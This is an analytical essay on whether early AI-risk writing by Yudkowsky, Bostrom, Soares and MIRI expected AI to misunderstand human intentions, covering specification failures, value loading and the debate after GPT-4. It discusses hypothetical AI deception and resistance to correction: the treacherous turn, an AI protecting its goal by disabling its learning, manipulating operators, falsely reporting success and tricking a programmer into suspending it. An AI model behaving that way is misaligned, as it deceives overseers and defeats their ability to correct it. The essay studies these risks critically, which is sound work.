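Other commenters doubted that the building would explode at all. One argued that people get rescued from burning buildings much more often than explosions throw them out. Suppose a firefighter has a 1 in 10 chance of carrying your mother 30 metres away, and an explosion has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of throwing her 100 metres. If the pump resets 99.9 per cent of the rescues and none of the explosions, the rescue is still 100 times likelier. If it resets all but one in ten million rescues, the explosion is 100 times likelier. Yudkowsky had the second kind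 of setting in mind, at least for money, since he suggests a reset probability of 99.999999 per cent for an outcome that pays only $10.

Others replied that the pump draws on the probabilities of physics, not on people's rough sense of how fires usually end. That may make the explosion plausible after all, or it may mean that the most probable outcome is a broken sensor. In either case, how badly the wish goes depends on how strongly the pump favours greater distance. Better understanding would not change the result, because the pump has no mechanism for using it.

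### The preface of May 2024

To support his 2024 denial, Yudkowsky writes that the story is not literally about an AI, and that he would have used one if he had wanted to say what AIs can't do. He says the story is about the "algorithmic complexity" of human values, which is roughly the length of their shortest complete description. That complexity matters because it determines how much has to get into a superintelligence's preferences.

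Much of the original wording supports him. He wrote in 2007 that a finite message could describe all the judgements a person would make, but that the message might not be small. He also wrote that a safe genie must "share the same values that led you to make the wish". He never wrote in the post that a superintelligence could not predict what the person in the wheelchair wanted.

Yudkowsky went further in his reply to cubefox, a commenter who thought the post had "not aged well" because the language model InstructGPT already followed instructions much as people meant them. He used 13,333 bits as a stand-in for the complexity of human values, and said the true figure was somewhere between a hundred and a billion. He said the post establishes only that these bits have to get into the preferences, not that getting them there is hard. As far as the post shows, people might simply type in 13,333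 yes-or-no answers. He added that if someone had asked him in 2007 whether a superintelligence could predict people's answers about the burning building, he would have said "OBVIOUSLY yes".

That last statement fits what Yudkowsky wrote in 2001, but his account of the post is narrower than the post itself. In 2007 he complained of a "seemingly unlimited number of required patches" and called the Open-Source Wish Project futile, except as an illustration of how not to think. A reader learns from this that it is hopeless to state what you want condition by condition, which is a claim about how difficult the task is. Yudkowsky later said much the same to Barnett in a comment under the post, writing that its point was that "putting crisp physical predicates on reality" will not work "to say what you want".

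This is a problem of specifying goals, and the preface does not discuss it. Yudkowsky can truthfully say that he never doubted a superintelligence's ability to predict, but that doesn't answer the criticism that he taught people that goals are extremely hard to state. Barnett, who made that criticism, told him that he was criticising the larger argument in which people had used the parable, not the parable itself. Yudkowsky kept returning to whether the parable, taken by itself, was true.

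Yudkowsky is least convincing when he says that the post is not about AI. In a comment on the original post, a reader called Eric objected that engineers refine a technology for its users as they develop it, so nobody would end up selling a device this dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough pump could bring more powerful pumps into existence, causing "an explosion of optimization power" that trial and error could not control. He added that what had seemed to work while the genie was weaker than you would then stop working. This is his argument about seed AI applied to the pump. The post itself also mentions "higher levels of genie intelligence", at which the genie does things that nobody would think of.

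One commenter made this case against the preface and called the story a parable in which the pump stands for powerful AI, but warned against taking every detail literally. The commenter said readers should not conclude from a mindless pump that AI will be mindless, just as someone who reads that the kingdom of heaven is like a pearl should not look for it in oysters. Another participant answered that the mindless device was a way to discuss the task without discussing any particular machine that performs it. Both are probably right. Yudkowsky removed the mind to examine the wish by itself, and he expected people to apply the lesson to AI.

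The device in the story has no mind, so it is no evidence about whether an intelligent machine would understand us. The story therefore can't support the charge that Yudkowsky expected AI to misunderstand people, or show that he expected AI to understand them. Readers who apply the story to AI have to decide what the AI knows about the mother.

Some readers responded to the story by doubting whether the genie could know what somebody wants. One commenter suggested wishing for the genie to interpret wishes "how I interpret them" and asked whether anyone could find a problem with that. Someone answered that people have a dozen conflicting impulses, and that what they mean by a wish may depend on how much they slept and what they had for lunch. Others thought the genie would need an extraordinarily exact model of the person.

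Another commenter made a better objection to Yudkowsky's conclusion that no safe wish is smaller than an entire morality. The commenter argued that a genie need not share your values, because it could want to give you whatever you would give yourself if you had its powers, and then find out what that is. A goal that refers to your values can be much shorter than a description of them. Yudkowsky's own 2004 proposal works in a similar way. His conclusion is therefore too strong, unless he counts everything the wish refers to as part of the wish.

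A further objection is that the preface treats complexity as a problem for an AI's preferences but not for its understanding. This commenter argued that it must affect both, because the longer something's shortest description is, the harder it is to learn to predict. The extra learning would hardly matter for a superintelligence with plenty of evidence about people, but it could matter a great deal for a seed AI. The complexity of human values is therefore also a reason to doubt that an AI would understand them early on, although Yudkowsky doesn't make that argument in the post.

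### Ghosts and golems

In "Ghosts in the Machine", posted on 17 June 2008, Yudkowsky answered people who thought an AI able to rewrite its own code would delete any constraints its programmers had given it. He asked where the decision to delete them would come from. As he had told Hibbard in 2006, the AI is the code, and no separate self reads the code and decides whether to follow it.

He illustrated the mistake with anecdotes about beginners. One student filled a Pascal program with English comments explaining what it should do, and asked how else the computer would understand. Another expected the computer to rearrange the program's instructions, because anyone could see the right order.

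The computers in these anecdotes understand nothing, and Yudkowsky added that an AI would not see what seems obvious to its programmers unless they knew how to make it see. That claim is about an AI when it is first switched on. It is good evidence that he did not expect a seed AI to start with common sense, but no evidence about what he expected of a superintelligence. A new reader could still easily conclude from the anecdotes and this claim that he expected AI to be as obtuse as those computers.

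His argument about the separate self holds whether or not the machine understands English. His remark about obvious things has held up less well, because language models learned a great deal of common sense from text, even though their developers could not have written it down.

Muehlhauser and Helm's 2012 chapter comes closest to describing the literal-minded machine that critics complained about. They ask the reader to imagine an unstoppable "Golem Genie", named after the creature in Jewish folklore that does exactly as it is told. The genie will return in fifty years and demand a consistent set of moral principles, which it will then enforce precisely throughout the universe. If you tell it to maximise pleasure, it will use everything it can reach to make copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasant possible experience.

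Muehlhauser and Helm then apply the idea to a very powerful AI and assume that it is literal, meaning that it recognises only precise specifications of rules and values and violates common sense. "Recognises" suggests that the machine would not understand a loosely worded wish. It could also mean that only the precise rule influences what the machine does, whatever else it knows. They do not say which they mean.

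The genie in the story makes no mistake about the principle. Someone asks for as much pleasure as possible, and the genie provides it. This is another failure of specification, because the request was a bad description of what people value. But the chapter assumes from the outset that the genie is literal, so the story cannot show that a powerful AI would be. Loosemore's complaint about machines that interpret their goals "in an extremely literal fashion" is a much fairer criticism of this chapter than of Yudkowsky's story about smiling faces.

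### A tool that explains its plans

Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute" on 11 May 2012. He thought it would be extremely dangerous to set a powerful AI to maximise any utility function, even one its designers believed to be Friendly. He asked why anyone would have to build an AI like that, and gave Google Maps as an example of an alternative. It compares routes and displays the best one, which the user can ignore. Karnofsky called this kind of software a tool, as opposed to an agent, which carries out the plan that scores highest.

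A general tool of this kind would calculate which action scored best on some measure, then explain the action and its likely effects in terms people could follow. If the measure was bad, they would notice before anyone acted. In the hospital, the tool would report that sedating all twenty patients would reduce the pain score to zero, and the nurses would reject the plan. Karnofsky needed the tool to describe its plan honestly and well enough for the nurses to judge it, but not to know what they really wanted.

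Yudkowsky replied in June that a good explanation is much harder to produce than Karnofsky's comparison suggests. A driver cares about a few things, such as time and distance, and Google's engineers know what they are. A plan for curing a disease or reorganising an economy would have far more consequences than anyone could read about. The AI would have to select the important ones, which would require some grasp of what people consider important.

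A tool might leave the sedation out of its summary because it didn't know that nurses would object, or because its programmers gave it a bad rule for choosing what to report. Yudkowsky's reply is therefore about both what an early AI would understand and what its programmers would specify. He doesn't argue there that a superintelligence couldn't work out what matters to people. Karnofsky's proposal looks better if AI understands people while it is still weak, because the tool could then pick out the consequences they would want to hear about, though it would still have to report them honestly.

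A long thread under Yudkowsky's post on wishes discusses a similar question. One side recommended asking a clueless genie how it planned to grant the wish, and telling it to think again if it described an explosion. They argued that only a malicious genie would hide the explosion, since a clueless one wouldn't know that you minded. The other side answered that a superintelligence might use strategies nobody could understand, and that its plan might change society in subtle ways that are hard to explain.

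Jiro, a commenter on the first side, argued that the comparison between genies and AI fails because a genie might not know what you mean, but a superintelligence must. This is the paperclip argument that Bensinger quoted and answered in his 2013 essay. Someone in the thread similarly replied that telling a computer "do what I mean" has an effect only if someone has already programmed it to respond.

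Another commenter in the thread agreed that a superintelligence that misunderstands people may be a contradiction in terms, but said that this did not help when programmers set its goals. The commenter proposed having the AI first build good models of everything it met while affecting as little as possible, and giving it a goal only later, when it would understand the instruction to do what people want. One person replied that people find the category "affecting" obvious but cannot define it, so an AI might kill everyone early on to make sure that it caused no larger disturbance later.

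Most of this supports Yudkowsky's account of what he and his colleagues believed, because the people defending their position repeatedly grant that the AI would know what we meant. One comment is harder to reconcile with his account. Its writer asked about Jiro's background in computer science and explained that people at MIRI were debating how likely others were to believe that "no superintelligence could be dumb enough to misinterpret what we mean". According to the commenter, some in that debate would say that elite computer scientists would get the question right once they took AI seriously, so they evidently thought the belief was false. Read literally, this means they thought a superintelligence could misinterpret us, which the 2024 preface denies MIRI ever claimed. But "misinterpret" may have been shorthand for doing something we did not mean, in which case defenders of the early stories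 were using the same misleading word as their critics.

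## "Superintelligence" and when understanding was expected to arrive

Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* came out in 2014 and reached far more readers than the Friendly AI writing had. In it, Bostrom is fairly clear that a superintelligence would understand what people mean and might do something terrible anyway. But he never says in one place when an AI would start to understand people, so readers have to piece his view together from several chapters.

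### "Make us happy"

In chapter 8, Bostrom introduces perverse instantiation, in which an AI satisfies its goal in a way that defeats its programmers' intentions (pages 120 to 122, according to the EA Forum's *Perverse instantiation*). He starts with an AI whose final goal, the thing it pursues for its own sake, is to make us smile. It paralyses our faces into permanent grins. When the programmers forbid it to touch our facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. The programmers then tell it to make us happy instead, so it puts electrodes in the pleasure centres of our brains. Bostrom adds that the AI could do this more efficiently by copying our minds into a computer, drugging the copies digitally, recording a minute of their bliss and replaying it for ever.

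He imagines a reader objecting that a superintelligence must know we didn't mean that. He answers, "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant." But its goal refers only to our happiness, not to its programmers' intentions, so knowing that everyone would hate the recording gives it no reason to stop.

At least one early reader took Bostrom's "may" as a plain yes. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 12*, summarised the chapter for an online reading group that December. She asked whether such an intelligent AI wouldn't know what we meant, and answered, "Yes, it knows". *Superintelligence 12* also lists the conditions for a failure this bad, one of which is that people have already built an unprecedentedly competent agent. Bostrom is firmer in chapter 12 of the book, where he writes that a superintelligence should easily come to understand human intentions, and that the difficulty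 is getting it to pursue the values people describe in the way they intended. It is therefore unfair to cite the book as predicting that a superintelligence would be confused about what we want.

After Gemini 3 came out, LessWrong users argued about whether Bostrom expected AI to understand human intent before it became superintelligent. The sentence they quoted doesn't settle this, because in it Bostrom answers an objection about an AI that is already superintelligent. In the next lines, which are more useful, he says that the AI might find out what its programmers meant so that it can pretend to care, until it is strong enough to stop them from switching it off or changing its goal. It therefore understands them while they can still interfere. But this is weak evidence that he expected understanding in an AI of modest ability, because the AI might already be far more intelligent than its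 programmers and lack only the means to resist.

### How a weaker AI would look

Earlier in chapter 8, Bostrom describes what he calls the treacherous turn. He imagines years in which driverless trucks crash and military drones fire on civilians because the AIs controlling them make errors of judgement. Engineers respond by building more intelligent systems with more common sense, and the accidents become rarer. People conclude that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is. A team then tests a seed AI in a closed environment, where it behaves well and improves as its intelligence increases. The team takes this as good evidence that it can let the AI out.

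Bostrom argues that an AI with bad goals would behave the same way, because cooperating while it is weak would get it released, and it would no longer need to cooperate once it was strong. He therefore predicts that a weaker AI would probably look helpful and increasingly sensible, whatever its final goals.

Barnett's observation that GPT-4 generally does what people intend is consistent with this prediction, but it does little to confirm Bostrom's fears, since a friendly AI would also behave well. Bostrom's argument applies only to an AI that can work out that people are testing it and that pretending to be friendly would benefit it. If an AI can't work this out, its good behaviour is better evidence of what it is like, though not of what a more capable successor would be like.

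### Too simple to be given our values, then too capable to accept them

Chapter 12 is about value loading, the problem of giving an AI a chosen set of values as its own goals. Programmers can't list every situation a superintelligence might face, so they need a general rule. If the rule mentions happiness, they have to define happiness in a programming language, ultimately in terms of mathematical operations and the contents of computer memory. Bostrom compares this with vision, which seems easy only because our brains do it without our noticing the work involved.

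Bostrom thinks we can't wait until the AI is intelligent enough to understand an ordinary explanation. By then it would already have a final goal, and almost any goal would give it a reason to resist having that goal replaced. Bensinger had relied on the same argument when he distinguished the seed from the superintelligence.

In its first year, the hospital's machine might have concepts of pain scores and bells but not of a patient's wish to be awake when their children visit, so its programmers can't make that wish part of its goal. By its third year it has the concept, but it is already working to minimise the pain score and will prevent the programmers from changing that goal if it can.

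Bostrom therefore wanted programmers, ideally, to install the right motivation before the seed AI could fully grasp human concepts and intentions. He gave safety as the reason, so this is advice about the order of steps, not a forecast that an AI would go straight from the first-year machine to one that can defend its goals.

He even discussed how to create a stage in between, when the AI understands the values its programmers want it to have but is still safe. In what he called motivational scaffolding, programmers give a seed AI a simple temporary goal and replace it once the AI can represent those values. To stop the AI from resisting, they might hold it at this stage by trying to stunt its ability to strategize and scheme while letting more harmless abilities develop further. They could also choose a temporary goal that makes it welcome their guidance.

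In Bostrom's account, programmers have to engineer this early understanding. GPT-4 had a somewhat similar mix of abilities, though no one had held back its strategic ability. It was much better at explaining what people want than at carrying out a long plan against them. Bostrom saw two problems with scaffolding. The AI might become powerful before anyone had replaced the temporary goal, and an AI of human ability might be so opaque that programmers would struggle to change its goal. The second problem remains even if understanding arrives early by luck.

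### Values in a sealed envelope

Bostrom's other proposal for avoiding the timing problem is value learning, in which the AI's final goal stays the same while its beliefs about that goal improve. He imagines people writing down some values, sealing them in an envelope and giving an AI the goal of realising whatever values are inside. The AI doesn't know what they are, but even with little knowledge of people it can guess that they are more likely to include reducing suffering than covering lakes in plastic bags.

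An ordinary utility maximiser scores an action by adding up P(*s* | *a*) × U(*s*) over outcomes, with U fixed. A value learner considers many candidate functions U and weights each by the probability that it is right. Its score for an action is the sum, over outcomes *s* and candidates U, of P(*s* | *a*) × P(U is right | *s*) × U(*s*).

Suppose the machine on the ward assigns a 90 per cent probability to the envelope describing good nursing and 10 per cent to it describing quiet. If the goal is good nursing, the sedated ward scores 0 and the well-nursed ward scores 10. If the goal is quiet, they score 10 and 6. Sedation then has an expected score of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1, and nursing has 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6. More evidence about the nurses widens the gap. A machine with quiet as its fixed goal would still score the two wards 10 and 6, however much it learned about nurses.

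In this design, understanding people better makes the AI behave better, and it has no reason to resist what it learns, because its final goal never changes. But programmers still have to define what makes a candidate "right", and do so in a young AI that may lack the concepts. Bostrom said how to do this was an open question.

In chapter 13, Bostrom asks which values programmers should give an AI if they could install any they liked. He recommends indirect normativity because people have often been badly wrong about morality and probably still are. Under this approach, programmers would give the AI a way of finding the right values and leave much of the thinking to it. His main example is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which requires an AI to interpret us better than we can ourselves.

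Another option in the chapter is to tell the AI to do what is morally right. Bostrom suggests that programmers might first give it a general command of language, at least as good as an ordinary adult's, so that it could understand what "morally right" means. It would then get better at moral philosophy as it became superintelligent. Here the AI understands ordinary language before it is superintelligent, though Bostrom offers this only as a possibility.

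The best evidence of when Bostrom expected AI to understand language is in chapter 1, in a discussion of AI's history rather than safety. He reports a common view that understanding language at a fully human level is "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building a machine with general human-level intelligence. He writes that whoever built an AI that understood language as well as an adult would very probably have built one that could do everything else people can do, or be very close to it. He later argues that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence is more likely to take between minutes and a few years than decades.

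Bostrom probably expected an AI to understand people before it became superintelligent, but not long before. The LessWrong user who cited Bostrom's book against the idea of early understanding was wrong if they meant that Bostrom ruled it out. Even a few years between understanding and superintelligence would have been enough for programmers to make some use of an AI that understood them.

### "Only modestly harder" than a sentence in English

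A short exchange on LessWrong in 2010 suggests that Yudkowsky held a similar view. It took place in the comments on *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, a post criticising how his institute presented itself. The post was up by 17 August, since another LessWrong post of that date links to it.

A sceptic in the comments could imagine a machine that might someday understand an English sentence, but not a superintelligence that controls Earth's destiny, which the sceptic considered to be on a completely different scale. Another commenter called controlling the planet "only modestly harder" than understanding an English sentence, and compared the gap to the one between George W. Bush and Einstein. Yudkowsky replied, "Well said".

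Someone else wrote the line and Yudkowsky approved of it, but people have since credited him with writing it. The writer goes on to say that "EY makes a similar point", which Yudkowsky would hardly have written about himself. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett introduces the exchange as a 2010 comment by Yudkowsky, and only a quotation mark in the margin shows that the first sentence is someone else's. Commenters in the later debate then discussed what Yudkowsky had been saying about English and the Earth.

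The line is about how much harder one task is than another, but its author also drew a conclusion about time. Computers had taken a few decades to get from playing legal chess to beating grandmasters, and the author doubted that getting from understanding English to controlling the Earth would take that long. In 2023, one of Yudkowsky's defenders pointed out that this prediction could still come true if superintelligence arrived within a few decades of language models. But a prediction that allows for twenty years or more gives little support to the claim that understanding would come too late to use.

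Someone else in 2010 objected that people would once have said the same about playing chess well, and would have been wrong. The reply was that understanding requires a much deeper model than playing does. On this view, a fairer comparison would be a machine that could learn any board game without having the rules programmed in. Another participant pointed out that the word "understanding" already suggests general intelligence. If that is what the author meant, the line is close to being true by definition, and it doesn't cover a program that handles English very well but can do little else.

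Yudkowsky's approval is therefore good evidence that he thought real understanding of language would come late. But it is a passing remark, and nobody in the exchange connects it with how to give an AI its goals, so the exchange doesn't establish Gallabytes's 2023 claim that Yudkowsky made that connection.

### The admission about language ability

Bensinger admitted that he and Yudkowsky had not expected such language ability "so early". This is better evidence because it doesn't depend on interpreting a joke about Einstein. Barnett quotes the admission in a footnote to his October 2023 post, so Bensinger made it before Barnett published his argument.

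In defending the old stories, Bensinger agreed that the Outcome Pump, which Yudkowsky had described as taking no English input, is bad at language. But he said this assumption wasn't "load-bearing", since even if someone connected the pump to a good conversationalist, its user would still have to get the right content into the pump's goal. He also argued that if people at MIRI had ever thought poor language ability was a big part of the problem, it should be easy to find one of them saying so at some point in twenty years.

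Yudkowsky made a similar concession in an interview after GPT-4 came out. He said the model was already "hanging out for longer in a weird, near-human space" than he had been visualising, and that in 2012 he would not have picked large language models as the way forward. He had imagined AIs with all the relevant abilities and not thought enough about AIs with only some of them. In a late 2021 discussion of GPT-3, Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, asked Yudkowsky whether the model's abilities supported Paul Christiano's rival views. Yudkowsky called them "some evidence" for a viewpoint close to Christiano's.

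Many other people were surprised too. According to *Language models surprised us*, experienced forecasters predicted in mid-2021 that the best score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, would rise from 44 per cent to 57 per cent by June 2022. It reached 68 per cent, which they had considered very unlikely. The forecasters were wrong about how fast language models would improve, but Yudkowsky and Bensinger were also wrong about the order in which abilities would arrive. The order matters more here because it determines what people can do with an AI's understanding before the AI becomes dangerous.

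### What people could do with early understanding

Suppose an AI understands what the nurses mean years before any AI could take over a hospital. The programmers can show it their draft pain rule and ask what might go wrong. If its answer shows that unconscious patients would count as free of pain, they can fix the rule. They can also use its ratings of thousands of imaginary wards in training, or have it check another AI's plans for consequences people would object to. One critic of Yudkowsky suggested that even a model as weak as GPT-3 could help with these checks by filtering for the consequences people care about.

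If an AI gains the same understanding only after it can protect its goal, the programmers get none of these benefits. The AI may know exactly what is wrong with the rule, but it has no reason to tell them, and they may no longer be able to change it. Bostrom's warning about waiting too long applies most strongly in that case. Early understanding removes much of the first half of his problem, which is that the machine is too simple to have the concepts its programmers need.

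An AI's understanding of human values doesn't solve the problem of motivating it to follow them, unless people can use that understanding to shape its motivation. In the 2023 debate, Bensinger wrote that the main problem was to aim a superintelligence safely and reliably at any specific goal. He considered getting from there to the right goal a smaller problem, though not a trivial one. He thought an AI that explains our values well would help mainly with the smaller problem. A corrected rule about pain, for example, is useful only if training produces a machine that follows it.

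Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, is more hopeful about training. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he rejects the comparison with human evolution, partly because AI systems are exposed to human values during training. Yudkowsky had used our taste for ice cream as an example of a desire that evolution produced without selecting for it. Pope replies that ice cream didn't exist while humans were evolving, so natural selection couldn't act against a desire for it, but developers can penalize an AI for behavior they don't want.

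This is a good reason to think that early understanding makes motivation easier to instil. But developers can punish only what an AI does in training. A much more capable AI might later find or invent things it never encountered in training, just as our ancestors never encountered ice cream, and its developers would have had no chance to correct its desire for them.

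## MIRI papers and talks, 2014–2018: was stating the goal called a separate problem?

Between 2014 and 2018, MIRI's researchers said plainly in papers and talks for computer scientists that a very capable AI could work out what people mean. They also said that people did not know how to state a goal for such an AI, even one as simple as filling a cauldron with water. The texts differ on whether getting an AI to act on people's intentions is a separate problem from stating the goal or the same problem in other words.

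### What natural selection "intended"

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) lists three challenges for programmers on its first page: creating an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals they give it, formally specifying beneficial goals, and making sure the agent helps them correct its design, because early versions will contain mistakes. Soares cited the report in January 2015 as *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, so the copy titled "Agent Foundations" is later.

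The agenda therefore treats specification as a separate challenge, with its own section. The section opens with the example of a superintelligence designed to cure cancer, which steals resources, fills the biosphere with robotic laboratories and kidnaps people to experiment on. The programmers presumably wanted it to cure cancer without doing anything bad, but they left out the second condition, which depends on culture and shared knowledge.

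Soares and Fallenstein say that it wouldn't be enough for the AI to work out the intended goal, and they compare it to people who use contraception. Natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only because it leads to reproduction, but people who learn this don't decide that contraception is abhorrent. They go on wanting what they wanted before. An AI could likewise work out what its programmers intended and keep the goal it already had, unless they had deliberately built it to pursue their intentions. Soares and Fallenstein cite chapter 8 of Bostrom's book for this, the chapter with the AI that makes us smile. A contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) makes the same point by separating an agent's utility function from its beliefs about the world.

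The comparison with contraception is good evidence that MIRI's researchers accepted in 2014 that AI would eventually understand what its programmers intended. People can understand the "intention" of natural selection, which made them, without adopting it, and this one case is enough to show that understanding doesn't guarantee adoption. It doesn't show how often programmers would fail if they tried to make an AI adopt their intentions, since natural selection wasn't trying to do anything.

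In the next paragraph, Soares and Fallenstein call the operators' intentions a "complex, vague, fuzzy, context-dependent notion" and say that writing them out in full for a machine is "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks". They conclude that programmers would have to build an AI that learns these intentions. They point out that nobody can write a rule that picks out cats in pictures, but people can build a system that learns to recognise cats from examples.

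The paragraph about contraception and the one after it together argue that an AI pursues our intentions only if its goal refers to them, and that nobody can write that goal out by hand. Someone who quotes only the first paragraph will conclude that MIRI thought the hard part was making an AI care, and someone who quotes only the second will conclude that it was saying what people want. The agenda as a whole treats specifying a goal and building an agent that reliably pursues it as two problems, but in the section on specification, "pursue our intentions" and "have our intentions as its goal" describe the same problem.

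Far more of the agenda is about reliable agents than about specification. Soares and Fallenstein chose topics on which researchers could make progress straight away, so the difference isn't evidence that they thought specification was easy.

They also left out work that people could safely hand over to an AI, such as work on language. They wrote that a sufficiently capable automated engineer could contribute to natural language processing even if its own linguistic abilities were "initially lacking". They imagined an AI that was good at engineering and poor at language, whereas GPT-4 was much better at language than at science. The passage supports Bensinger's later statement that nobody at MIRI considered poor language ability a big part of the problem, since the AI could fix it. It may also explain why they had made no plans for an AI that was good at language and not much else.

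### A goal that leaves things out

Soares (2015) developed this argument at greater length in *The Value Learning Problem*. MIRI released a revised version on 29 May 2016, and Barnett quotes its remark that extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task. Nearly the same sentence is in the 2015 version, so the claim is more than a year older than his citation suggests.

Soares discusses Hibbard's proposal to reward an AI for human expressions of happiness, noting that Hibbard had acknowledged the flaw in 2012. He describes the possible outcomes by how many human-shaped objects look happy, how big they are, and how much they matter morally. In ordinary life, almost everything that looks like a happy person is a person, about two metres tall, who matters. But Hibbard's goal depends only on how many there are, so the AI makes vast numbers of smiling dolls that are easy to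 make.

Soares then writes, "The problem is not that the agent is deliberately misinterpreting its goals". The goals contain no information about size or moral worth. In MIRI's papers, this is the most direct rejection of the literal-minded genie, and it predates GPT-4 by eight years.

Soares concludes that if human values are as complex and fragile as Yudkowsky had argued, specifying them correctly by hand is "difficult if not impossible". He then uses the same words about recognising cats, but adds that the task isn't hopeless, because a machine can learn it. GPT-4 learned about people from text, so its good answers to ethical questions don't contradict what Soares said about writing values by hand, but they are relevant to the problems he expected with learning, which take up most of the paper.

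One of these is the problem that examples can teach the wrong lesson, as in the story of the tanks. Programmers might show an AI happy people labelled good and suffering people labelled bad, but never think to include a smiling robot labelled worthless.

Soares would like the AI to notice such gaps and ask about them. But he imagines one that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation, and doesn't ask whether people need brains until long after its programmers have lost interest. This AI doesn't know what people care about, which makes it one of the clearest examples in MIRI's writing of a machine that lacks early understanding. A language model would be unlikely to make the same mistake.

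Soares wrote that an AI with a good enough model of humans may already have the information it needs to see that people care more about brains than about breezes, "given that the right question is asked". He thought the difficulty would be designing the AI to use that information in the right way. So he was describing a specification problem that remains even when the AI understands people.

He also discusses a problem unrelated to the complexity of human values. Suppose programmers want an AI to make diamond, which they define as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. They write a tool that finds atoms in the AI's model of the world. The AI then learns nuclear physics and replaces its model with one made of protons, neutrons and electrons. The tool finds no atoms in the new model, so every outcome the AI thinks likely scores the same, and its goal stops working even though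 it knows more about diamond than before. MIRI called this problem ontology identification. Barnett says that complexity of value was MIRI's main reason for thinking goals hard to specify, but here the goal is simple and the difficulty is connecting it to what the AI knows.

Soares proposes a "do what I mean" design for using an AI's understanding. The programmers mark one part of the AI's world-model as the model of its operator, write rules that extract the operator's preferences from it, and let those preferences change how the AI rates outcomes. He warns that the AI might then manipulate the operator into having preferences that are easier to satisfy. He also warns against inferring preferences only from what people observe. If an operator asks the AI to hide a friend who is in danger, it could abandon the friend, report that all is well, and use the resources it saved to make the operator's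 life nicer. The operator might prefer everything they saw but not what happened to the friend.

In this design, the programmers have to extract the preferences from the AI's knowledge and then make the AI act on them. Soares asks for both when he writes that a superintelligence must learn what people consider valuable "and be motivated by this knowledge". He calls the two tasks together "value learning", which is probably why people on both sides of the later argument could quote him.

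Soares gave another example in which the tasks differ. An AI that currently values smiling robots may predict that further training will lower the rating it gives them. Like Bensinger's seed, it may then protect its current goal, in this case by removing the part of itself that learns. Soares thought that to prevent this, the AI needed a separate property called corrigibility, which means having no incentive to resist correction.

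### A function from physics to value

MIRI's terminology is most explicit on Arbital, a reference site for which Yudkowsky wrote. Arbital describes value identification as "pinpointing valuable outcomes to an advanced agent and distinguishing them from non-valuable outcomes". The phrase "to an advanced agent" means that value identification involves getting the distinction across to a machine, not just people drawing it for themselves.

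The Arbital entry on the problem of fully updated deference, which Barnett quoted to Bensinger, is more demanding because its function would have to get from a "complete but purely physical description of the universe" to our true values. For the hospital ward, the input would be something like the position of every particle in the building. The function would have to find the patients among the particles, tell whether they were awake, and then judge whether the ward was a good one. If you ask a language model about a ward where a machine has sedated all twenty patients, you have already identified the patients and said they are sedated, so the model only has to judge the ward. GPT-4's answers are therefore good evidence about the last step and much weaker evidence about the first two.

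The entry adds that superintelligences would probably be good at gathering data and working out the state of the world, so such a function "probably solves the whole problem". It doesn't list making the AI care as a remaining task, because it assumes a machine that tries to maximise whatever function its programmers give it. Once they have the right function, they are more or less finished. The entry therefore treats specification and motivation as one problem, which supports Barnett, although the function it describes goes far beyond what he claims for GPT-4.

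Arbital also distinguishes this from writing our values down by hand. Programmers could instead write a rule that arrives at those values once the AI has taken all the evidence into account, as Bostrom's AI with the sealed envelope was meant to do. The rule could be much shorter than the values. But the entry says nobody had, as of 2017, proposed a formal rule of this kind that others didn't immediately reject.

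### Filling a cauldron

Yudkowsky used the cauldron from the Disney film *Fantasia* in a talk at Stanford on 5 May 2016. In the film, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to carry water, and it floods the room. Yudkowsky replaced the broom with a robot whose utility function is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty.

Suppose the robot has poured in enough water to be 99 per cent sure that the cauldron is full. It can't be certain, because there might be a leak. Its expected score is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99. If it keeps pouring, the probability rises to 99.9 per cent and the expected score to 0.999. The function has no penalty for flooding, so the robot keeps pouring for even this small gain.

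In the slides for *AI Alignment* (2016), Yudkowsky compares this with a person's utility function, which also gives −10 if the workshop floods, +0.2 if it's funny, −1,000 if someone dies, "and a whole lot more". If more pouring were certain to cause a flood, the score on the person's function would fall from 0.99 to 0.999 − 10 = −9.001. A robot with that function would keep pouring only if the chance of a flood was below about 1 in 1,100. The abridged transcript, MIRI's *AI Alignment*, omits the minus signs from the penalties for the flood and the death, so the slides are the better source for quoting these figures.

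Adding a penalty for floods would not be enough. The robot can always make it slightly more likely that the cauldron is full, perhaps by building more robots to guard it, and its score never quite reaches 1. Yudkowsky treats this as a separate difficulty. A goal that sounds limited still gives the robot a reason to use every resource it can get, so anything the programmers forgot to mention is at risk.

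This is a failure of specification, because the robot does what Mickey's function rewards, and a flooded room scores very well. Barnett describes the broom as following its instructions literally, which fits the film, but in the talks Mickey gives it a function, not an order in words. The robot could also know what Mickey wants. When Yudkowsky adds a suspend button, he considers a robot that is "strategic enough to understand the programmer" and tricks him into pressing the button, because being suspended is an easier way to score.

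The talk supports Bensinger's later explanation that the cauldron was meant to expose a gap in the theory of rational agents. In the abstract of *The AI Alignment Problem* (2016), Yudkowsky supposes that you could formally specify the preferences of an arbitrarily powerful agent, then asks, "could you get it to safely move one strawberry onto a plate?" His test for understanding a problem was whether you could write a program to solve it on a computer with unlimited power. Such a program could solve chess by searching every possible game, but nobody knew how to write one for the cauldron.

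Yudkowsky showed this by trying to make the robot care about having a low impact. He summarised the result as "We can't figure out how to say 'low impact.'" One attempt penalises an action by how many things it affects in the robot's model of the world. This seems to work until the robot discovers gravity. Every particle it moves then affects every other particle in its model, so all actions get the same penalty. Another attempt penalises the robot for how far it moves things from where they would be if it did nothing. A robot that cures someone's cancer might then make sure the patient still dies, to keep the death statistics unchanged.

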